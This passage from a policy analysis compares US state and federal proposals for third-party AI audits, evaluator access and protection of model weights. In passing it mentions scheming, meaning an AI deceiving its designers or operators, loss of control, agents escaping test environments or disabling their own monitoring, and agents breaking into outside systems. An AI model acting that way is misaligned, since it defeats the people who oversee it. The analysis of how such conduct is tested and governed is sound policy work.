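| False statements | An express ban on knowing, material misrepresentation in the report | No express ban, but the auditor must certify that the audit followed the law |
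| Limits on the audit | Not mentioned | The report must describe gaps in evidence and access |

The missing confidentiality rule is odd, because the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations had said that any system of AI auditing should impose a duty of confidentiality. The agency may still write one into its standards of professional conduct. Until it does, the contract between the developer and the auditor will mostly determine what the auditor may reveal. Developers may not mind, because the deleted rule would have let an auditor answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator without the client's consent, and a contract can be stricter.

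Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency must keep the report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years. An auditor may not silence or punish an employee who reports the firm to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection covers only evidence that the auditor has broken AB 1405, so it does not cover an employee who discovers during an audit that a developer's model is dangerous and tells the state.

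The law sets no fines. After giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. Removal would be serious for a firm that depends on covered audits, since it could no longer sell them in California. For accountants, the agency must notify the state accountancy board, which investigates under its existing powers. The law names no penalty for a firm that sells covered audits without ever having registered, and the agency can't remove such a firm from the register because it isn't on it. The Attorney General would presumably have to use other laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

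### Which audits the register covers

In 2025, AB 1405 defined a covered audit as one that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. Few if any audits met that definition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) said that no such requirement existed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a year later that California had still not enacted one. Bills then before the legislature proposed yearly audits of companion chatbot operators.

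The signed law defines a covered AI audit more broadly, as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An audit can meet this definition even if no statute requires it.

If a large developer voluntarily hires a firm in 2029 to check whether its staff follow the framework that SB 53 requires, the firm will have to register. A firm that checks a chatbot operator's legally required procedures for users who mention suicide will probably have to register too. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably won't, because it is examining the model's abilities and not the company's controls. The laboratory might have to register if the developer had promised that test in its framework and asked the laboratory to confirm that it had kept the promise.

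An audit under the Illinois law alone probably falls outside the definition too. AB 1405 refers to "state law" without naming the state, but auditors register under a list of *California* laws. The two states' framework duties are so similar, however, that a developer would probably buy one audit for both, and from 2029 that auditor would need to register in California.

### A title without a right of entry

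Registration allows an auditor to sell a service. Designation as an IVO adds a title that may help the auditor win clients, but no other clear legal privilege. The clause on evidence in court applies to any audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813, whether or not an IVO performs it.

Neither law entitles an auditor to see a document, interview an employee or query a model. The clause removed from SB 53 in August 2025 would have given auditors all the materials they reasonably needed. Under the 2026 laws, a developer may limit an auditor to its published framework and a meeting with its lawyers, and the auditor's only legal recourse is to refuse the work or describe the gap in the report. AB 1405 requires auditors to give that report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

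The state could discover indirectly how little a developer had shown its auditor. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, and when someone reports misconduct by an auditor, the agency may obtain the information it needs to investigate. But this power is for investigating auditors, and the agency can use it only after someone complains.

Some developers have asked for more than California's laws, which don't require developers to engage an outside auditor or give one access. The Assembly committee quoted a policy proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which the law would require developers of the most advanced models to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement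 with the developer's conclusions. It would have to keep confidential information secret but would otherwise be largely free to publish what it liked.

Their supporters can answer that a mandate needs competent auditors first. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits had been the lack of rules on who may perform them and to what standard. It based this on a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others complained that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent". Yet they wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, which would have started to supply those rules. The Business Software Alliance, which also opposed AB 1405, told the Senate committee that it was concerned about any legislation creating audit systems for private companies' AI. The new laws remove one of the industry's better arguments against a mandate, but the industry would probably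 still oppose one.

Sen. Jerry McNerney said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that SB 813 showed California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom calling on the federal government to pass national regulations. For now, an auditor has a much stronger legal position in Illinois, where a large developer must admit one, than in California.

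### Will competing verifiers become lenient?

Competition among verifiers could worsen a problem Illinois already has, which is that auditors depend on their clients for business. Credit rating agencies are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A strict agency risked losing business to a competitor, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

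The danger was greatest in SB 813's first version, because the certificate would have been so valuable. A developer facing lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The signed law offers developers much less, which reduces their incentive to seek a lenient assessment but also their willingness to pay for a strict one.

Hadfield and Clark's answer was for the government to supervise the private regulators and judge them by results. A regulator that let its clients fall short would lose its licence, so it would have a financial reason not to be lenient. Supporters of SB 813 described a similar division of labour in summer 2026. The Alliance for Secure AI wrote to the Assembly committee that the commission would set the standards and independent auditors would apply them. Auditors could then compete on price or speed, but they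 would all have to use the same standards.

That is a good reply to the leniency objection, but it applies better to the June bill than to the signed law. The legislature deleted the duty to write common standards, and each applicant now proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency can reject a weak proposal or suspend an IVO for ignoring appropriate standards. It could also use its criteria to require fairly uniform methods. Otherwise, two IVOs could use tests of very different difficulty on the same model, and the developer could hire the one with the easier test.

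Judging IVOs by their results is even harder, because the catastrophes that concern frontier developers are rare and a lenient IVO might go many years without one. The agency would have to examine the IVOs' assessments, which SB 813 doesn't require them to submit. It will get annual summaries of their methods. A careful official might notice from these that one IVO's tests are easier than another's, unless the IVO has redacted the relevant part as a trade secret.

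## Federal evaluators before deployment: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its predecessors

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S.2938, under which the Energy Department would test the largest AI models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and they could not release a model unless they took part. They also could not choose their evaluator, whereas an Illinois developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a milder one the next year. The bill has not left committee.

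### Three earlier federal proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal first proposed a licensing system, in a short outline of September 2023 reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with a new independent oversight body. The body could have audited any company that sought a licence, though the outline did not specify what the auditors could see. Independent researchers would have received the data they needed to evaluate a model's performance. The outline also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, because regulators who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it.

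Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but no licensing bill followed. When he and Hawley took up federal testing again in 2025, they left licensing for the Energy Secretary to consider in a later report.

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators wrote a much more detailed plan, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear technology or cyber operations. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, described the office's main tool as a take-home test. Officials would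 have designed it, and the developer would have run it on its own model and sent in the results.

The test would have measured risk against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Suppose a biologist working from textbooks could complete three of the ten steps needed to make a pathogen, and seven with the model's help. The four extra steps would be the model's contribution. The government office would then have judged whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, using a standard scoring guide and relying on tests that the developer ran.

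The office could also have requested any additional materials it considered necessary. It would have had 90 days to finish a review and could have prohibited the release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced a risk to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. However, the text did not clearly require a developer to wait for the review. A company might have released a model the day after submitting its results, before the office had prohibited it, unless the Commerce Department had used its power to set timelines by regulation.

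Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended and he retired. It expired without a vote.

The voluntary alternative is the Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, write guidelines for private evaluators. Developers could ignore the guidelines, and evaluators would see only what developers agreed to show them. The title of a 2024 announcement by Hickenlooper's office, *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, suggested more than the bill would have required, since no company would have had to admit an auditor.

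The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first version, MeriTalk reported, but it did not become law. Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced it in July 2025, and the Senate referred it to the same committee. By November 2026 Hickenlooper wanted more than guidelines and named robust requirements for third-party evaluation as one of his priorities, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

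### What developers would have to hand over

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue or spending threshold, and the system need not be general-purpose. A small company that trained a large enough weather model would have the same duties as OpenAI. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed another law. That would make it hard to adjust the threshold as training methods improve.

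The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to start training. This means a developer's duties could begin months before it has a finished model to test.

They would also apply to models that a company keeps for itself. The ban on deployment covers access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release, so it would not stop a company from using a model internally. But every developer would have to participate in the testing program, whether or not it planned a release. This is an important advantage over a rule that applies only at launch. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that companies had not been fully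 transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

The access clause requires developers to provide, on request, the materials and information "necessary to carry out the program". Its examples are the system's code, training data, weights, "interface engine", and detailed information about its training and architecture. "Interface engine" is probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

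An auditor under SB 1047 or the Illinois law would have to argue that it needed the weights. S.2938 names the weights explicitly, so the department would mostly avoid that argument, although a developer could still claim that a particular test doesn't require them. The bill also names the training data, which the department could use to check whether a model did well on a safety test only because it had already seen the answers.

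The clause's examples all concern the model. The clause does not mention staff interviews or records of how a company decided to release the model, so the department would have to argue that these count as necessary information. The department might therefore discover that a model can help make a weapon without learning that the company's own testers had warned about it.

### What the Energy Department would test

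The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to open an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams, testers who act as attackers, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. They would have to attack a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those it would face in the real world. Where feasible, independent outsiders would also conduct classified assessments.

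The bill's long list of adverse incidents includes use of a model as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning deception of the system's designers or operators. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It is hard to see how a laboratory test could predict that a model will erode the labor market.

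The list also includes loss of control, defined to cover any system behavior that goes against the operator's instructions. If a shop told its chatbot to answer in Spanish and it answered in French, that would technically qualify. Officials would presumably ignore such cases, but they would still have to decide which of the listed dangers deserved their limited time. Romney's bill settled that question by limiting the tests to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

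Each participating developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the department examined, and Congress would receive an analysis of the test results. The bill does not require the department to publish anything. Blumenthal therefore overstated its effect in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, when he promised that the bill would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI.

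Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. If the program opened on its last permitted day, the plan could draw on about nine months of testing. It would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing. The Secretary would also have to advise Congress on whether to create a new office or agency or provide more money. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

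The tests are therefore partly meant to collect evidence for a later law. California's SB 53 has a similar aim but relies on the companies themselves for evidence, which S.2938 would not do.

### A model would not have to pass

Under S.2938, a developer may release a model only if it participates in the program and provides the materials that the department requests. The bill contains no safety criteria for release, though some early press coverage described it as a system of federal approval. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria".

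In the earlier example, a company's model answers nineteen of twenty questions about dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department could run its own harder test, conclude that the model was dangerous and say so in its report. The company could still release the model, as long as it had cooperated.

The bill does not define "participate", so it is much less clear how long a developer would have to wait before releasing a model. A developer could argue that it participates by handing over its files and answering questions, and so may release the model the next day. The department could argue that participation lasts until the tests are finished. Under that reading, a slow test would effectively prohibit release, because the bill sets no deadline for completing tests.

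The same word also causes a problem at the start, because the duty to participate would apply as soon as the bill became law, which could be 90 days before the program existed. Read literally, the bill would block every covered release until then. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to do something impossible, but the sponsors could have avoided the problem by delaying the duty until the program opened.

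The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that refused to participate for a year would owe at least $365 million, even if it released nothing, whereas Illinois would charge it no more than $1 million for a first failure to have an audit. Yet S.2938 does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it. Romney's bill was more careful about procedure:

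| | Romney's bill, 2024 | S.2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The developer, using a government test | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Deadline for the government | 90 days for each review | None |
| Ground for stopping a release | A risk the developer has not sufficiently reduced | Failure to participate or provide materials |
| Appeal | To the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to decide | None |
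| Daily fine | At most $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Money for the evaluator | $50 million authorised | None |

Romney's bill made the possible consequences for a developer clear, but S.2938 would leave developers to guess how the department would interpret one verb.

Some later proposals would require the government to get outside approval before blocking a release. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft under which only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act would use emergency orders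 instead.

S.2938 does not give officials the power to block a product. Testers may find it easier to report bad news as a result, because less depends on each finding. But a developer could ignore a damning report and launch the product anyway, and Congress would learn about the report only when the department next summarised its results.

### No rules for keeping the weights safe

S.2938 would entitle the Energy Department to some of the most valuable trade secrets in the country, including model weights, but it sets no rules for safeguarding them. It does not require the department to encrypt the files, limit who may copy them, use them only for testing, or return or destroy them after a test. The program would end after seven years, but the bill does not specify what would then happen to the weights the department had collected.

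The bill's requirement for classified testing is somewhat reassuring, because the testers would need security clearances and would work in protected facilities. But the requirement applies to the tests, and a company's weights would not necessarily become classified by being used in one.

Other federal laws would fill part of the gap. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authority. These laws cover the release of information by officials, but don't specify how a department should stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. They may also be poorly suited to the outside assessors, or to the department's national laboratories, where most staff work for contractors.

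Romney's bill required procedures to protect the proprietary and sensitive information that companies reported to the government. It also directed federal security agencies to set cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights, though only developers would have had to follow them. The ATOMIC Act, a 2026 House bill, would protect trade secrets and other proprietary information, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

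The Energy Department could write good security rules without an instruction from Congress, and it would probably try to. But it could lawfully request the weights before the rules were finished, and the 90-day deadline would encourage haste. S.2938 doesn't let developers impose any restrictions of their own, whereas Illinois arguably lets them impose so many that an auditor can't work properly.

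### The case for a government evaluator

The best argument for using government evaluators is that some tests require classified knowledge. Suppose a model produces a plausible-looking design for part of a nuclear weapon. A private evaluator may not be able to tell whether the part would work, because the correct design is classified, but a weapons scientist at a national laboratory can. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the ATOMIC Act's two lead sponsors, based her case for that bill on the laboratories' nuclear expertise.

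The argument is weaker for other dangers. An aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private testers might have the right expertise to find out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division makes sense because testers don't need secret information to see that an agent has disabled its own monitoring. S.2938 would put both kinds of test under the Energy Department but let outsiders take part.

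The government also has no client to lose. It would give every company the same tests, so results could be compared across models, which California's SB 813 does not guarantee. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in September 2026 that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Officials face other pressures, however. The president can fire the Energy Secretary, and a president who wants faster AI development may not welcome a report that a leading American model is unsafe. The government also buys AI from some of the companies it would test. An evaluator's leadership can change quickly, as it did recently at CAISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

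S.2938 offers little protection against such pressure. It has no conflict-of-interest rules, although its sponsors had called for them in 2023, and no guarantee that a critical report would reach Congress unaltered. Requiring each developer's full report to be sent to the relevant committees, in classified form if necessary, would have helped. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 wanted both binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. That combination would let each evaluator expose the other's mistakes, though it would cost more.

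### Objections to giving the government the weights

The most serious objection is the risk of theft. A spy who wants the weights of every leading American model currently has to break into several companies. If the Energy Department collected them all, one successful attack might be enough.

Giving the department a copy of the model would add a second place from which to steal it. Supporters could reply that the department has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades and may well have better security than a young technology company, but even excellent federal security would not reduce the total risk, because the company would still have its own copy. Testers also can't keep the weights in locked storage, because they need to run them on many powerful computers.

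A better reply to the theft objection is that the government rarely needs its own copy of a model's weights. Officials could query a model with its safeguards removed while the weights stayed on the company's computers, and they could run tests that require retraining at the company's offices. S.2938 would permit this, because the Secretary chooses what to request, and Congress could easily make it the normal method. The ATOMIC Act seems to move toward this approach by requiring companies to provide "secure access" and technical information. The theft objection is therefore strong against S.2938 as written but much weaker against government testing in general.

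Developers would also object to surrendering their trade secrets without payment or any promise about their use. They could point to the provision requiring the program to develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department that held a company's weights would also be drafting plans for taking the company over. The bill gives the department no power to carry out those plans, but it was unwise to give both jobs to one office without limiting what it could do with the weights.

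The outside assessors may be a more immediate threat to trade secrets. An official is unlikely to start a rival AI company, but an expert the department brings in for a month might work for one the following year, which the bill does not forbid.

Delay would hurt developers whichever agency ran the tests. A competitor may overtake a company that waits three months to release a model. Under Romney's bill, a review, the notice of its result and an appeal could have taken 185 days in total. President Trump's voluntary framework of 2026 limits the government to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to other partners.

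A long wait before release is easier to justify for an open-source model, because the developer can't recall it if someone discovers a danger after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it at once. S.2938 does not distinguish between the two. Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, supports review before deployment as long as it is "appropriately calibrated", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. One way to calibrate it would be to set a short fixed time limit for most models and a longer one for open releases.

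It is also doubtful that the department could do the work. Its laboratories have supercomputers and many excellent scientists, but testing frontier models is a specialised skill, and the companies can pay much more for it. Romney's bill authorised $50 million and let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. S.2938 provides neither money nor hiring powers. Congress could add money later in an annual spending bill, but the department would have to open the program within 90 days, probably with staff borrowed from other work.

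This shortage makes the unclear meaning of "participate" more important. An understaffed program will hold up every large model in the country if developers have to wait for their results, and will let many models reach the public untested if they don't.

### Why the bill has not left committee

The Senate referred S.2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action since. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who signed on in March 2026, was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had cosponsored the bill by then. According to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

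The bill conflicted with White House policy from the start, and industry opposition is another plausible obstacle. Two months before Hawley introduced it, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that favoured innovation and fewer barriers over safety rules, as FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted. A Republican committee chairman had little reason to promote a bill that Trump was likely to reject.

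The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, later worked on a different proposal with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the three were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The Secretary could also have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which already employs the government's AI testers, and the committee may have preferred to build on their work. S.2938's choice of the Energy Department suits tests for nuclear risks but probably did not help the bill in this committee.

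Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. But the House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said existing laws were sufficient. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

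The rival talks didn't succeed either. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that they had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley promoted a new plan to make companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Such a law would work mainly through lawsuits and prosecutions after the damage, while S.2938 would have federal evaluators look for the danger before deployment. Hawley could support both, and he had asked for a vote on S.2938 only two weeks earlier.

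The ATOMIC Act, by Maloy and the California Democrat Sara Jacobs, is the closest the House has to a companion bill. It would also create a seven-year testing program at the Energy Department, but only for nuclear risks. It would cover companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. That threshold would exempt the small weather company and cover a well-funded startup with hardly any sales, which a revenue threshold would miss.

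S.2938 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate there. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators.

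A new bill might also choose a different evaluator. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and its former chair, published a framework in October 2026 under which NIST would write mandatory safety standards. Government and private testers would evaluate models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. An aide told Roll Call that the penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, but that the senators still had to negotiate them. Cantwell has not yet published legislative text, so her plan leaves open who would hold the weights.

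## The FRONTIER Act: a compliance audit and a licensed assessment

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would test models itself. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would instead have private firms audit and assess the leading developers, and the Commerce Department would license the firms that do the harder job, the assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum described such independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review.

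Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The sponsors were revising it in November. As introduced, the bill would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers and a continuing adequacy assessment of the very largest. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

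### The tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and a company must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
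| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

All three tiers cover only companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model. The printed bill misprints the computing threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the usual 10^26. Even the smallest frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.

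The very large tier begins at about $1.7 billion of revenue and $3.3 billion of AI spending a year, if both are spread evenly over three years. The spending test exempts a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain, which the Illinois law might cover because of the chain's sales. But the revenue test still exempts a well-funded startup with hardly any sales. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, pointed out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. He wants companies that meet either test to fall in the very large tier. The lower tier has a smaller version of this gap, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI will often have $50 million in sales.

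The revenue and spending of affiliates count too, but the bill defines affiliates as entities that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. The drafters presumably didn't intend this and could fix it by adding two words.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Yet the bill tells the official to take account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. King wants the official to be able to raise or lower that threshold, and it is hard to see a good argument against this.

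King defends the tiers by comparing them to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. King therefore favors reserving the slower licensed assessment for the companies that pose the most risk. However, a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years could match the leading companies' best model and still need only the compliance audit.

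### The compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of qualifying as large if that is later. The auditor wouldn't need a licence. Much of the clause follows Illinois SB 315, including the requirement of "demonstrated competence", the ban on financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and the ban on fees that depend on the result.

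The audit is narrower than the one in Illinois. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so the company with the twenty-question pathogen rule would pass. An Illinois auditor also checks other duties, such as the ban on false statements.

Illinois has no equivalent, though, of the Under Secretary's duty to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements might prohibit such a weak rule, but the FRONTIER Act is vague about how far the Under Secretary may go. The requirements must address each item that a framework covers, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Under Secretary could satisfy that by making developers state their thresholds clearly or by setting the thresholds directly. Developers would probably challenge government-set thresholds in court, and they could quote Trahan's summary, which calls the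 rulemaking power "narrow".

The access clause is better than the Illinois one. The auditor gets "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The word "personnel" means the auditor may interview staff, which SB 1047 and the Illinois law left open. "Systems" seems to include the computers that hold the test records. It may also include the model, though a compliance auditor would struggle to explain why the job required the weights.

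But the bill repeats the Illinois secrecy terms, including the limits on note-taking and copying, and doesn't require them to be reasonable. The audit report must cover the same points as in Illinois, from material deviations to internal controls.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight would begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. He is right about the records, because the bill makes developers keep their audit reports but not a log of their decisions as they make them. An auditor who arrives ten months after a release and asks why the company went ahead may have to rely on people's memories. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Germer's point about independence also applies to the compliance auditor, because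 the developer chooses and pays the auditor and no official licenses it.

### Does the Under Secretary see the full audit report?

The bill's provisions on government access to the audit report conflict. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports. Another paragraph lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see the report on request, but only with the redactions the bill allows in published documents.

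The redaction rules, however, include a duty that Illinois lacks. A developer that redacts anything it publishes under this part of the bill, including the audit report, must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. So the Under Secretary would receive the full report automatically under one paragraph and could ask for a redacted version under another.

A developer would argue that the specific paragraph on audit reports overrides the general rule. It could add that a right to request the redacted report is useless to an official who already has the full one. It could also argue that the part of the bill on IVOs expressly gives officials the "unredacted" assessment report, and that Congress could have used the same word for audits if it had wanted the same result.

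The Under Secretary has the better argument, because a developer can obey both paragraphs by sending the full copy and also granting access to the redacted one. The right to request is still useful on this reading because the Attorney General does not receive the unredacted copies. The conflict probably arose because the drafters combined two sources. The paragraph on requests is nearly the same as the Illinois provision, while the duty to send unredacted copies is an addition to the redaction rules in the sponsors' June draft.

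An official who reads the full reports can notice that one auditor is much more lenient than the others. Nobody in Illinois is well placed to do this. But developers can reasonably worry that audit reports could become public, because the bill exempts IVOs' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) but not audit reports. FOIA's general exemption would protect trade secrets, but perhaps not every embarrassing passage.

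### The licensed assessment

A very large developer must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The assessment covers the company's internal use of its models as well as the models it sells. The bill does not clearly stop one firm from doing both the audit and the assessment.

The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. This avoids requiring companies to hire an assessor before one is available. However, the bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence, so an Under Secretary who never licensed an IVO would postpone the assessments forever.

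The IVO can request the same things as the compliance auditor, including access to staff and systems. It has a stronger case for access to the model, because it must decide how dangerous the model is and so has good reason to query it with its safeguards removed. The model's weights are again not on the list of things it can request. A developer could offer to run the IVO's tests on its own computers, which would be enough for most purposes.

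The secrecy terms a developer sets for an IVO must be "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on taking notes about ordinary files would be hard to defend under that wording. The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. Its duty of confidentiality comes mainly from the developer's terms and from rules that the Under Secretary would write. Those rules must include a secure way to process sensitive information. Subcontractors would have the same obligations as the IVO. The bill itself sets no fine for an IVO that leaks a secret.

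The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a short timetable:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
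4. By the thirtieth day, the developer sends the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Both parties receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over the final wording before an official sees it. However, the bill doesn't forbid the IVO from showing the developer a draft.

If the IVO decides between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to warn both parties. For example, if it approved a model in March and an update in May made the model much better at designing pathogens, it couldn't wait until its next regular report in September. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance to reproduce an earlier result.

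### What follows a bad assessment

The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. Suppose the IVO concludes that the twenty-question rule is far too weak and recommends blocking any model that answers ten correctly. The company could reply that it will change nothing. The IVO would then state that this response is inadequate, and the company would publish a redacted report. The model could stay on sale, and the company would still have complied with the assessment requirements.

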